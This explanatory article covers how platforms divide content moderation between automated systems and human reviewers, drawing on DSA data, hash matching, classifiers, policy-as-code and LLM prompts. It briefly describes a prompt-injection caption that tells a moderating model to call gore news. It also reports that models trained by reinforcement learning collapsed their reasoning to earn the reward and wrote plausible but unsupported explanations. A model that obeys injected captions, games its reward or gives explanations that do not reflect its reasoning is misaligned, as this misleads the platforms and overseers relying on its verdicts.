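# Dividing policy enforcement between automated systems and human judgment

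## What does it mean to split policy enforcement between machines and people?

Policy enforcement means applying written rules to particular cases. A social network that forbids threats has to find them, and a company that lets a software agent spend its money has to stop purchases it never authorised. Both have a policy, a written statement of what they allow, forbid or require. When they find that the policy applies, they take enforcement actions such as labelling or removing a post, blocking a request or suspending an account.

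Machines already make most content moderation decisions, according to *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*, a paper by the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's rulings on Facebook and Instagram. People write the rules, adjust the machines, handle the cases the machines pass on and reverse some of their decisions. Most of the evidence on how well this division works comes from content moderation, because platforms do it on an enormous scale and European law requires them to publish figures about it.

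### One post, from upload to appeal

Suppose a photographer posts a picture of a man bleeding on a pavement after an air strike, with the caption "Another triumph of precision bombing". The platform's policy bans posts that mock the victims of violence but permits graphic news photographs behind a warning screen.

The first step is detection. Some systems compare each upload with items that reviewers have already judged, but this photograph is new and matches none of them. A user might report it, but more probably a classifier, a trained model that estimates how likely an item is to violate a policy, will score it within seconds. The blood raises the score, and the caption may too, since it can be read literally as praise for the bombing. Suppose the score is 0.91.

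The next step depends on the thresholds, the scores at which the system acts or passes the case to a person. TSPA, the Trust & Safety Professional Association, gives the example of a platform that automatically removes anything above 0.99 and queues anything between 0.8 and 0.99 for human review. With those thresholds, the photograph goes to a reviewer. If the platform had set its removal threshold at 0.9, the system would have removed the photograph before anyone looked at it.

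Some platforms now put a large language model between the classifier and the reviewer. Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026) explain in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* that running such a model over every post is often too slow and too expensive, so smaller models screen everything and the large one handles only grey-area cases, such as sarcasm. If a photographer posts a picture of a man bleeding after a bombing with a sarcastic caption, the model or reviewer has to work out whether the caption mocks the man or the people who bombed him. The photographer's other posts or the day's news might settle that, but the image can't.

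The platform then chooses an action. It can remove a post, demote it, restrict it by age, limit how others interact with it or attach a label. It can also cut off payments or suspend the account. In the bombing example, the policy calls for a warning screen if the reviewer reads the caption as criticism of the attack, and for removal if the reviewer thinks it mocks the victim. A removal may also count against the account, and the Oversight Board has warned that automated penalties can accumulate fast enough to disable an account.

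The photographer should then get a notice. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's law on online platforms, this is a "statement of reasons", which the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes as setting out the restriction, the grounds for it and the facts behind it. The photographer can then appeal and add the context the classifier lacked, which is that the picture is news and the caption is bitter. The Oversight Board has pressed Meta to let users add this sort of context.

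Users have challenged 165 million decisions through platforms' internal procedures since the DSA began to apply, and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). This reversal rate is not an estimate of the overall error rate, because some users who broke the rules appeal and many who were wronged never do.

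### Four jobs for people, at three moments

The photograph passed through several hands, most of them out of sight. Somebody wrote the policy and decided, perhaps years earlier, that news value could excuse gore while mockery could not. (How such a text becomes something a computer can apply is the subject of the next section.)

Other people tune the system by choosing its training examples and thresholds. This work deserves more attention than it gets, because a single adjustment can change the outcome of thousands of cases that no person will open. In one of the Oversight Board's earliest cases, a nudity classifier had removed pictures of breast cancer symptoms posted by an Instagram user in Brazil, although Meta's policy allowed nudity for medical purposes and the image had "Breast Cancer" written at the top in Portuguese. Meta improved how its software detects such signals, and over 30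 days in early 2023 the change helped send 2,500 items to human reviewers that the system would previously have removed.

A third person takes escalated cases, which a machine passes up undecided or a junior reviewer passes to a senior one. The photograph, at 0.91, is one of these. The fourth job is overriding, in which an authorised person replaces a decision the machine has already made. Escalation and overriding are easy to confuse because the same employee may do both on the same screen. But an escalated case is still open when it arrives, whereas a person who overrides has to disagree with a result already in force and undo it, after the post has come down and the strike is on the account.

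Human involvement also differs in timing. A reviewer may have to approve an action before anything happens to the photograph. The machine may instead act alone while staff watch its overall behaviour, ready to step in. People may also review finished decisions through appeals and sample checks. TSPA's *Uses of Automated Systems* uses the term "automated decision making" only when no human takes part before the decision, so a removal can count as fully automated even if a person reviews it later on appeal.

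Supervision matters most when the fault lies in the system rather than in one hard case. In March 2021 Twitter users discovered that the service was suspending people for up to 12 hours for tweets containing the word "Memphis". Reviewing those suspensions one at a time would not have solved the problem; somebody had to find the fault and switch it off. In late 2025 a bug at Meta more than doubled the number of false positives for what the company's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) calls "a very brief period".

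### How often the detector is wrong

A false positive is an action against something the policy allows, like the removal of the breast cancer post. A false negative is a failure to act against something the policy prohibits. The Oversight Board reviewed one involving a Polish Facebook post that urged transgender people towards suicide. The post showed a curtain in the colours of the transgender flag, with a line about curtains that hang themselves, and Meta's automated systems did not detect the coded message.

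Two measures describe how a detector balances these errors. Recall is the share of real violations it catches, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. A detector with excellent recall can still have very low precision, because its false flags can far outnumber its correct ones.

A hypothetical platform receives 10 million posts a day, of which 0.5% violate its policy. Its detector catches 95% of the violating posts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

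| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violates the policy | 47,500 | 2,500 | 50,000 |
| Complies with it | 99,500 | 9,850,500 | 9,950,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | 9,853,000 | 10,000,000 |

The detector catches 47,500 violations and wrongly flags 99,500 posts. Of its 147,000 flags, about 32% are right. In general:

precision = (prevalence × recall) ÷ (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate)

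Many of the detector's flags are wrong because prevalence, the share of posts that violate the policy, is low. Compliant posts outnumber violating ones by 199 to 1, so even a small error rate on compliant posts produces more false flags than correct ones, although the detector catches most violations. If 5% of posts broke the rules, about 83% of the same detector's flags would be correct.

Half a percent is a realistic figure. According to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), TikTok removed about 188.3 million of the more than 42.2 billion videos that users published in the second quarter of 2026, or roughly 0.4%. The rate can be lower for a single kind of violation. Meta, which measures prevalence by views rather than posts, put violent and graphic content on Facebook at 0.15% to 0.16%. At 0.15%, about one in eight flags from the detector above would be correct.

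Raising the threshold improves precision but lowers recall. Suppose a stricter setting cuts the false-positive rate to 0.1% and recall to 80%. The platform now flags about 50,000 posts a day, and about 80% of those flags are correct, but it misses 10,000 violations, up from 2,500. No setting eliminates both kinds of error. Using two thresholds, as in the TSPA example, eases this tradeoff. The system acts automatically on posts that score above the higher threshold, and people review those that score between the two.

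Accuracy, the share of all posts that a system classifies correctly, is close to useless in these conditions. The detector in the table scores 99.0%, but a detector that flagged nothing would score 99.5%. The same caution applies to the results that the DSA obliges the largest platforms to publish. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected those figures for the second half of 2025 in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*. Facebook reported accuracy of 100% (presumably rounded) and recall of 52%. YouTube reported accuracy of 98.9% and recall of 0.15% for user content. That recall is so low that a problem with the definition or the reporting seems more likely than a fault in the detector.

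Meta says that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items that users produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. Because this is a percentage of everything posted, it doesn't show what share of removals were mistaken. A rate just below 0.1% would also mean nearly 100 million wrongful removals for every 100 billion items.

### Why people cannot review everything

TikTok could not have people review every post. Its 42.2 billion videos come to some 460 million a day. If a reviewer spent half a minute on each, the company would need about 480,000 people working eight-hour shifts without a pause, every day of the year. It has 3,738 moderators for the European Union, down from 6,354 in October 2024 (Drecksler, 2026, *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*).

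Having people review only the removals would be a heavy load, but not an impossible one. Social Media Today reports that TikTok took down around 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them automatically and without human review. Spread over the 3,738 moderators, that makes about 154 removals per person per day, and the same staff presumably also handle reports, appeals and borderline videos. Volume therefore explains why machines must do the searching, but it does not fully explain why they also act alone. Cost and speed are also reasons. After the attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019, Facebook removed 1.5 million copies of the gunman's video within days, and its automated systems blocked 1.2 million of those at upload. If each block had needed human approval, many of the copies would have been either visible or held back from publication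 while they waited for review.

The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*, to which platforms must send their statements of reasons, has the broadest count of automated decisions. In early September 2026, it held 3,804,771,378 statements from 367 active platforms over the previous 180 days, or about 21 million a day. Platforms marked 43% of the decisions as fully automated.

The remaining 57% are not all human decisions. The European Commission's *API and Schema*, which specifies what each entry must contain, lists three options for how the platform reached its decision: fully automated, partially automated or not automated. A separate field records whether software detected the item. If a classifier finds the wounded man's photograph and a reviewer then removes it unaided, the entry should show automated detection and a non-automated decision.

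The database records only cases where a platform restricted something. It leaves out posts that a platform examined and left alone, as well as those it never noticed, so nobody can calculate recall from it. It also omits the content, so outsiders cannot check whether a given decision was right, and the user's options for redress. It does not cover hosting services that do not spread content to the public, such as cloud storage. Micro and small enterprises are exempt, as EUbusiness' *Brussels launches digital transparency database* (2023) noted at the launch.

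The Commission's records mostly concern product listings rather than speech. *DSA Transparency Database*, Maynard's independent re-aggregation of those records, shows that Google Shopping alone delists hundreds of millions of products a month. The 43% therefore describes online commerce at least as much as social media.

The social media entries have their own problems. Trujillo and colleagues examined all 630 million statements that the eight largest social platforms submitted for the second half of 2025. TikTok marked 91% of its decisions as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram marked none, although both describe extensive automated moderation in their separate summary reports. X reported almost no automation but dated its decisions to the day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues call implausible. Pinterest, LinkedIn and YouTube also reported far more automation in their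 summaries than in the database. In nearly all of these mismatches, the database shows less automation than the other evidence suggests, so it probably understates how much social media enforcement runs without people. The study did not cover Google Shopping, which affects the 43% figure more than any of these platforms.

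## How does a written policy become something a machine can enforce?

The policy that covered the air-strike photograph can be shortened to "no gratuitous images of injury, except in news reporting". A trained moderator can apply that clause as written, but software can't until somebody turns it into code, a bank of known images, a classifier trained on labelled examples, or instructions for a language model. A platform may use all four on the same post, and each loses a different part of the clause's meaning.

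### Why "gratuitous" is harder than "injury"

Legal theorists distinguish rules from standards. Louis Kaplow, a legal economist at Harvard, argued in *Rules versus Standards* (1992) that they differ in when the law gets its content. A ban on driving above 55 miles an hour is a rule because lawmakers set the limit in advance, while a ban on driving at "excessive speed" is a standard because a court decides after the drive what counts as excessive. Rules take more work to write and standards take more work to apply, so a rule saves work overall when the same situation comes up often.

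Rules seem to suit a platform with hundreds of millions of uploads a day. "Gratuitous" is a standard, and a platform could replace it with a list, such as visible organs, severed limbs and open wounds. Reviewers would disagree less often, but the list would catch an important war photograph and miss a picture of a bruised face that somebody posted for laughs.

"News reporting" has what the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called "open texture" in *The Concept of Law* (1961), even though it looks more factual. General words clearly apply to some cases and doubtfully to others. A ban on vehicles in a park plainly covers a car, but it may or may not cover a child's electric toy car. Hart traced the doubt to limited foresight. If the people who wrote the ban never thought of toy cars, they never decided whether quiet in the park matters more than the children's fun, and a better definition of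 "vehicle" can't recover a decision they didn't make. Similarly, "news reporting" plainly covers a broadcaster's bulletin, but the platform still has to decide whether it covers a bystander's video, or a campaign group reposting a ten-year-old photograph on an anniversary.

### Policy as code

Policy-as-code is policy written in a formal language that a program evaluates to allow or deny a request. Two such languages are Rego, used by the open-source engine Open Policy Agent, and Cedar, developed by Amazon. The program takes a structured record as input. Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language* lists API requests and configuration data among the typical inputs. A Cedar request states who is acting, what they want to do and to what, and any relevant circumstances, such as the time of day.

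In Cedar, the sample clause might look like this:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"publish", resource);

forbid (principal, action == Action::"publish", resource)
when   { resource.showsInjury && resource.isGratuitous }
unless { resource.isNews };
```

The first statement lets anyone publish anything. The second blocks any post marked in the record as a gratuitous image of injury, unless it is also marked as news.

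Cedar needs the first statement because it denies by default. According to Cedar's documentation, a request fails unless some policy permits it, and one matching "forbid" overrides any number of permits. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, used automated reasoning to prove both properties and that the order of the policies doesn't matter. An auditor can therefore read the "forbid" statement alone and know that no permit elsewhere cancels it. Hashes, classifiers and prompts come with no such proof. Default deny suits a payroll database, where a forgotten permission should lock people out. A social network normally lets people post unless something is wrong, so it has to write the blanket permit and give up most of the protection of default deny.

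Missing data is a typical cause of failure. Suppose a gratuitous photograph arrives with no value for `isNews`. Cedar can't evaluate the condition, so it reports an error and skips the "forbid" statement. Only the "permit" statement still applies, so the photograph is posted. Cedar's designers accepted this because if any policy error caused every request to be denied, one faulty policy could shut down an application with a hundred sound ones. The application can still read the error report and decide differently. Rego can produce the opposite result. A Rego rule for removing posts would probably include the line `not input.isNews`. Rego treats the missing value as undefined, and "not" succeeds on an undefined value, so the photograph would be removed. The outcome therefore depends on how the language handles missing values, a convention that the policy's writers may never have heard of.

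Even with complete data, the code doesn't determine whether a photograph is gratuitous. It reads the answer from a field that a person or a classifier has to fill in before the program runs. The platform could set `isNews` by checking whether the account is on a list of registered publishers, but a freelance photographer may not be on the list. Code works well when the relevant facts are already recorded, such as the age of an account, the size of a payment or the permissions of an AI agent.

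### Matching against known images

Hash matching reuses old decisions. Reviewers judge an image once, and the platform stores its hash, a short string of digits computed from the file. Software then compares the hash of each new upload with the stored hashes and reports whether any match.

An exact, or cryptographic, hash changes completely if a single pixel changes. Two different files almost never have the same one, but resizing a picture is enough to prevent a match. Perceptual hashes tolerate small edits. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), from the British communications regulator Ofcom, describes a simple one. The software turns the image grey, shrinks it, divides it into a five-by-five grid and averages the shade in each square. Each square then gets a 1 if it is brighter than the average of all the squares or a 0 if it is darker, producing a 25-digit hash. Compressing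 the picture changes few of these digits, so the software counts the positions where two hashes differ and declares a match if the count is below a set limit.

PDQ, which Facebook announced in *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019), converts an image's broad pattern of light and dark into 256 binary digits. The digits for two unrelated images should differ in about 128 places. PDQ's developers treat a difference of 30 or less as a confident match.

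Similar hashes mean that two pictures look similar, not that they show the same subject. In Ofcom's example, two very similar photographs of different hamburgers may match, but two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not. *MONET* (2026), which describes a large image dataset, reports that an older method called pHash assigned nearly identical 64-digit hashes to unrelated images of small objects on plain backgrounds, including a bee, a motocross rider and a coffee mug.

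Such accidents multiply as the bank grows, because each upload meets every entry in it. In *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) put the tolerable false-match rate for a service with millions of items at one in ten million comparisons or lower. Even that rate can be too high for moderation. If *p* is the chance of a false match in one comparison and *N* is the number of entries, then, treating comparisons as independent,

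chance that an innocent upload matches something = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

With a million entries and a *p* of one in ten million, this comes to about 9.5%. The hypothetical platform with 10 million posts a day would get roughly 950,000 false matches among them. To bring that down to 100, it would need a *p* of about one in a hundred billion. Real false matches tend to cluster on plain or near-duplicate images, so the formula is only a rough guide, but it shows why a limit that works for a small bank can fail for a large one. A stricter limit also lets more altered copies through. At one false match in ten million comparisons, the best image-matching models that Kazempourradi and colleagues tested missed about a quarter of altered copies.

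For the sample clause, the bank would hold photographs that reviewers have already found gratuitous, so hash matching would miss the new air-strike photograph. *CaseLinker* (2026), on software for investigating crimes against children, calls this a fundamental limit of hash systems, which cannot detect material that nobody has hashed yet. Hash matching also cannot apply the news exception, because a banked photograph will match whether a broadcaster shows it in a report on how it spread or somebody posts it to mock the victim.

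Matching therefore works best for material that is prohibited whatever the caption says, such as images of child sexual abuse. A false match can still do great harm. Different images can share a hash, so *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) calls human verification important in high-stakes uses. If an image is added to the bank by mistake, the system will also wrongly flag every copy of it.

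### Training on examples

A classifier can score images that nobody has seen before. Its makers collect photographs, people label each one as violating or allowed, and a training program adjusts the model until its scores fit the labels as closely as possible. The trained model then takes a new photograph, perhaps with its caption, and outputs a score like the 0.91 in the earlier example.

In this form, the clause is a set of pictures with the labellers' verdicts attached, and the word "gratuitous" no longer appears. If half the labellers count a bystander's video as news and half do not, the classifier learns something in between, and the platform may never notice that it hasn't settled the question. Such splits are common. Kath and colleagues describe a dataset of mostly implicit toxic statements whose annotators agreed only moderately about what was harmful.

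Classifiers also learn accidental patterns. The same survey reports that toxicity classifiers commonly flag harmless statements that mention minority groups and miss harmful ones that avoid obvious words. An injury classifier could likewise learn to treat blood as a sign of a violation and a broadcaster's logo as a sign of news. These patterns would hold often enough for it to score well in testing, but it would misjudge the freelance photographer's picture. A score of 0.91 doesn't show whether the classifier relied on such patterns, which part of the clause the photograph seemed to break, or whether the news exception counted at all.

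Changing the policy is slow because somebody has to label examples again. Liu, Lu and colleagues at Meta describe the usual timetable in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025). Policy staff label a few hundred examples, then spend a couple of months training expert reviewers, who produce a few hundred labels a week. Going from a few hundred good labels to a few thousand usually takes several months and multiplies the labelling cost at least tenfold.

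### Giving the policy to a language model

Policy-as-prompt avoids most of that delay. The operator gives a language model the post and a policy written in ordinary language, and the model returns a verdict. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two models built to interpret a developer's own policy each time they classify something. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) added a set of ready-made policies written as prompts.

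The sample clause is too short to be a good prompt. A fuller version might read:

> Remove an image of a human injury if the post uses the injury to shock, mock or entertain. Keep it if the post informs people about a real event, whoever the author is. Severity alone does not make an image gratuitous. Read the caption together with the image and allow for sarcasm. If the purpose is still unclear, answer "unsure".

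Writing this meant settling several questions that the clause had left open. For example, bystanders can now report news, and a lot of blood proves nothing by itself. The model can also receive evidence that isn't in the picture. The template that Liu and colleagues used has fields for the account's biography, stated country and recent posts, so a model could take into account that the photographer had been covering the war for months. Some systems also require the model to justify its decision. The prompt in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) requires a short explanation and word-for-word excerpts from the policy passages it relied on.

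This changes Kaplow's cost comparison between rules and standards. Standards were expensive to apply because a trained person had to think about each case, but a model can apply them cheaply. A platform therefore has less reason to replace a word like "gratuitous" with a crude list just because it handles many cases. Rules still have the advantage that people can tell beforehand what they forbid, and making standards cheaper to apply does not make them as predictable.

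A policy clause loses its stable meaning when it is used as a prompt. *Case as Judge* (2026) warns that small changes in a policy's wording or presentation can alter decisions about content that has not changed. Kath and colleagues cite a study in which the same model rated a sentence as harmful under one prompt template and neutral under another. They also cite another study in which two older instruction-tuned models flagged too little abuse, while GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2-Chat flagged too much, across several datasets and prompts. A platform that replaces its model may therefore become stricter without anyone having edited the policy.

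*Case as Judge* proposes deciding from precedents instead. The system retrieves similar posts that people have already judged, and when the policy changes, staff update the labels on those precedents. This is closer to how courts handle open texture, and the platform doesn't have to find the perfect wording. It presumably works less well on the first case of a new kind, because there is no close precedent.

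### What Meta's training experiments found

A company can also train a language model to apply its policies better. Liu and colleagues did this for three moderation tasks drawn from Meta's production data, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of giving it answers to copy. The model receives an instruction, the policy and the post, and writes a group of answers, each with its reasoning and a verdict. A program scores the answers and compares each with the rest of the group:

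advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

The obvious reward is one point for the right verdict. When the team tried that, the model's explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, until they were little more than "true" or "false", because the model could earn the reward without reasoning about the policy. A compiler can detect errors in a programming model's code, but moderation has no "safety compiler" to check the steps between a policy and a verdict.

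The team's substitute was a reward with four equally weighted parts. One checks the verdict against an expert label and another checks the format. The third encourages explanations of a suitable length. For the last, another language model or a human annotator grades the reasoning against a rubric, a list of points that a good explanation should get right. On one task, the additions had these effects on Qwen3 8B, a fairly small open model:

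| Reward | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and format | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| With length added | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| With length and rubric added | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.61 |

F1 combines precision and recall into one number, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). The improvement here came from the rubric, although the uncertainty ranges for the first and last F1 scores overlap (0.41 to 0.58 and 0.51 to 0.71). Even the best version's flags were wrong 46% of the time on this test set, far too often for it to remove posts unaided.

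The savings in labelled data are more impressive. Models trained by reinforcement learning on a few hundred examples often matched or beat models trained to imitate tens of thousands (supervised fine-tuning). Keeping only the examples on which the untrained model gave conflicting answers reduced the number needed further. With 61 of these, Qwen3 8B reached an F1 of 0.88, against 0.87 with all 677. The same model scored 0.61 on the same task in the table, so the two experiments must have differed in some other way. If the result holds up elsewhere, a platform could retrain a model soon after changing a policy, using little more than the examples its policy staff label anyway.

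Meta's team says its recipe is capable of "surpassing average human performance and approaching expert-level accuracy", but the paper reports no scores for human reviewers and compares models only with other models. Because expert labels serve as the correct answers, the figures measure how often a model agrees with Meta's experts, not whether those experts interpret a word like "gratuitous" sensibly.

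Under pressure to reach the right verdict, the models produced plausible explanations to fit it, sometimes without support in the policy. A fluent explanation is therefore weak evidence of how the model reached its decision. The models also gave probabilities close to 0 or 1 nearly every time, because they had usually reached a verdict in their written reasoning before giving the label. As a result, moving the threshold would change few decisions. On one task, having the model give a first verdict, answer narrower questions and then give a final verdict raised recall from 5% to 59%, with the threshold set so that 90% of flags were correct.

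### Is it enough to give a model the rules?

Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that writing a policy into a prompt isn't enough to enforce it, partly for technical reasons. A prompt influences a model without binding it, and the platform's policy is only one of several layers of instructions, which may conflict. The model's developer writes the top layer, which takes priority over anything the platform adds. Users can also try to override the policy through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in the content itself. For example, somebody could post a gory picture with a caption telling the model to classify it as news.

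The rest of their case is about who governs. On a large platform, specialists draft a policy and refine it with moderators and outside experts, and the people who will apply it come to understand it in the process. In a volunteer-run community, the moderators write the rules, argue over them and know the members. If a model applies the rules instead, Neumann and colleagues expect the volunteers to lose that expertise and the rules to shift towards whatever the model can interpret. Moderators may also keep the prompt secret to make evasion harder. Neumann and colleagues conclude that a model should only assist or supplement human decisions, because it cannot be held accountable for its own.

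The technical objections are sound, but they don't set language models apart as much as the paper implies. The paper reports no experiment, and its standard is a guarantee, which classifiers and human moderators can't provide either. A platform choosing among the three needs error rates. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* gives F1 scores of 82.9% for both sizes of the model on OpenAI's own moderation benchmark, and 79.3% and 79.9% on ToxicChat, a test built from real conversations with chatbots. The general-purpose models they were built from scored 2.5 to 4.2 points lower, so training a model to follow written policies helps. OpenAI says classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better. These results date from late 2025, and newer models probably do better.

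Models can also help write the policy. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) tested a system that researches a subject and drafts moderation rules from a one-sentence brief. When the researchers replaced expert-written sections of an advertising policy with these drafts, moderation accuracy stayed competitive in several domains. This weakens the claim that a usable prompt depends on long human deliberation, at least where accuracy is the goal, but it doesn't address who had a say in the rules.

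Unstable wording is a defect, but a platform can measure it. Before releasing a new prompt, staff can run it on a few thousand old cases and read the ones where the verdict changes. Neumann and colleagues recommend such sensitivity tests. For the injury clause, a test might show that adding "whoever the author is" allowed hundreds of bystanders' videos that the old prompt did not, and someone could then decide whether that was intended.

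Their argument from accountability does not fully support their conclusion. A hash can't be held responsible for a removal either, yet few people would insist that a moderator approve each copy of a known abuse video. The company that runs the system can be held responsible if users can appeal and somebody has the authority to reverse the result. The worry about communities is stronger because greater accuracy would not remove it. Even if a model predicted a forum's past rulings perfectly, the volunteers would have fewer occasions to argue about what "gratuitous" should mean there, and those arguments are how the forum updates its rules as its members change.

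## Which kinds of decision can be left to a machine?

A language model will return a verdict on almost any post under almost any policy. The platform still has to choose which verdicts to act on without human review, and that choice depends on the kind of decision as well as on the model.

### Six criteria

A rule is clear if trained reviewers apply it the same way. They nearly always agree on whether a picture shows a sexual act, but much less often on whether a remark is rude. When they disagree, nobody can tell whether a machine's decision is a mistake.

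Even under a clear rule, it may be impossible to check whether a decision was right. Impersonation and hate speech both have obvious cases, but only impersonation can be checked against an outside fact, such as a footballer's confirmation that an account isn't his. When the question is whether a joke was hateful, the right answer is whatever the platform's experts agree on. A company that can check answers can measure its error rate and fix the system.

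Decisions also differ in how much context they need, and a machine can use only context that someone has recorded. Judging a copy of a known child abuse image takes no context, while a reply may make sense only with the thread above it.

Urgency is a reason to leave a decision to a machine. A phishing page can empty a bank account within minutes, and a correct decision a week later won't bring the money back.

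The harm from errors varies even more. A seller loses some sales when a shoe advert is wrongly blocked, but a wrongly disabled account can end someone's livelihood. The harm from missed violations ranges just as widely, from a nuisance to a death. It also matters whether anyone can reverse the penalty, which a later section covers.

The last criterion is how quickly offenders adapt. Spammers and drug sellers change their wording as soon as a filter catches it. This used to be an argument for human review, but staff can now rewrite a language model's instructions in a day, probably faster than they could retrain thousands of contractors, although someone still has to notice the new wording first.

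These criteria serve different purposes, so they don't add up to a score. Clear rules and checkable answers let a company know how well its system works. The harm from errors determines how much evidence the company should want before relying on the system, and the need for speed determines whether it can wait for a person. The entries below are judgements, and a platform with different users might reasonably change some of them.

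| Content | Clear rule? | Checkable answer? | Context needed | Speed needed | Costlier error | Adaptation | Sensible division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Mostly | Often, from sending patterns | Little | Seconds | Misses, in bulk | Very fast | Machine decides; people check samples |
| Known illegal images | Yes | Yes, against the original | Almost none | Before publication | Both very costly | Altered copies | Machine blocks; a person confirms before a ban or police report |
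| Scams | Mostly | Often, from victims or the copied firm | Some | Minutes | Misses | Very fast | Machine decides; people investigate new schemes |
| Impersonation | Yes, except parody | Yes, by asking the real person | Some | Hours | Depends on the account | Fast | Machine takes clear cases; people take parody and disputed identity |
| Hate speech | At the extremes | Only against expert opinion | A lot | Hours, less in a crisis | Both costly | Coded words | Machine finds and ranks; people decide unclear cases |
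| Satire | No | Rarely | A great deal | Seldom urgent | Wrongful removal | Little | People decide |
| War footage | Gore yes, purpose no | Place and date sometimes | A great deal | Minutes to hours | Both costly | Old footage with new captions | Machine adds a warning screen; people decide on removal |

Satire is an awkward entry because it is a defence rather than a violation. It appears in parody accounts, in posts that quote a bigot to mock him, and in the caption on the air-strike photograph. A platform can send satire to human reviewers only if its software first flags the post as possible satire. If the software instead classifies the joke as a violation with enough confidence to act automatically, no reviewer will see the post until the user appeals.

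Known illegal images need a person to review them for a different reason. The rule is very clear, but a false accusation is disastrous. In the last quarter of 2025, Meta sent over 2 million reports of shared or reshared child abuse images and videos to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. An error rate of just one in ten thousand would have produced more than 200 false reports.

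### How Bluesky divides the work

Most platforms don't disclose how they divide moderation between people and software. Bluesky, a social network, publishes the labels that its moderation service attaches to posts, such as "porn", "rude" or "threat". Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, analysed about 10.7 million of these labels from 2025. The public record doesn't show whether a person or a program applied each one, so they measured the delay between a post and its label. They assumed that labels arriving in large numbers within seconds came from software and that delays of hours or days meant substantial human involvement.

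They also judged for themselves whether 1,000 labelled posts were harmful, taking about 111 from each of nine categories. The last column below shows how often they agreed with Bluesky that a post was harmful.

| Label | Median delay | Researchers agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Graphic media | 4.9 seconds | 80% |
| Porn | 5.5 seconds | 100% |
| Self-harm | 10.2 seconds | 92% |
| Rude | 8.4 days | 51% |
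| Threat | 10.8 days | 89% |
| Intolerant | 13.0 days | 67% |

Spam, which was not graded, had a median delay of 1.7 seconds. The division of work largely follows the criteria, with software handling pictures that can be judged on their own while people handle words whose meaning depends on who is talking to whom.

Delay is an imperfect measure of human involvement, because a moderator might spend only ten seconds on a post that a user reported after eight days. Half of the labels for complete removal arrived between 7.3 and 9.7 hours after posting, a range narrow enough that a scheduled process could also explain it. Still, Bluesky's transparency report confirms the main result that staff apply "rude", "intolerant" and "threat" labels by hand, but only 8% of "self-harm" labels. Labels for sexual art took a median of 10.8 days, although Bluesky reported applying none of them by hand. This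 delay supports the method, because most of these labels followed appeals from users whose art the software had misclassified, according to an earlier Bluesky report.

The researchers read each post on its own, although 97% of the "rude" posts in their sample were replies. Moderators who could see the whole conversation may have been right more often than the researchers, so the agreement figures don't show that Bluesky's software is more accurate than its moderators. The low figures are better evidence that people can conclude little about rudeness from a single post.

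The study's second test revealed a more serious problem. The researchers found 27 harmful posts in a random sample of 1,000, and Bluesky had labelled only six of them. With so few cases, the 22% recall is very uncertain (the 95% interval runs from about 11% to 41%), but 17 of the 21 missed posts were in the categories that people handle. Bluesky had labelled no harmful posts in those categories, while its software had caught six of the ten in the categories it handles.

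Singh and colleagues attribute this to the fact that moderators usually see only the posts that users report or software flags. Reserving hate speech for human judgment can therefore mean that nobody judges it, or that somebody judges it two weeks later, when most readers have moved on. Even a machine that handles hate speech badly may be better than that, particularly if it only brings posts to a moderator's attention.

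Some of the software's misses came from the rules people had chosen for it. Bluesky buys image scores from the company Hive and applies its own rules to them. The researchers collected 336 unlabelled images that closely resembled labelled ones and found 36 harmful posts that both Bluesky and their reconstruction of its rules had missed. In 22 of them, a relevant score was fairly high but below the threshold. The other 14 scored highly only in categories that the rules ignored, such as cleavage. Different rules would have caught many of these posts without a better classifier, but would presumably have caught more harmless pictures too.

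### TikTok's shrinking staff

TikTok now has about 40% fewer moderators for the European Union than it had in October 2024. In August 2025 it also announced plans to lay off hundreds of moderators in London, as Elton (2026) reports in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*. The company says it used automated detection to remove more than 97% of the 188 million videos it took down in the second quarter of 2026.

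That percentage is weak evidence that TikTok can do without the moderators. It is a share of removals, so it leaves out every harmful video that neither software nor people found. The remaining removals, up to 5.6 million videos in the quarter, probably include much of what is hardest for software to recognise. Lynda Ouazar, who moderated for TikTok for three years, told Elton that people protect the public from what gets past the algorithms. She describes handling material that includes terrorism, child sexual exploitation and self-harm.

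Layoffs can even raise the automated share. If half the moderators left and the rest found 2.8 million videos instead of 5.6 million, the share would rise from 97% to 98.5% while more harmful videos stayed online. To show that the cuts did no damage, TikTok would need to sample what people watch and report how much of it broke the rules before and after.

### Meta's plan of March 2026

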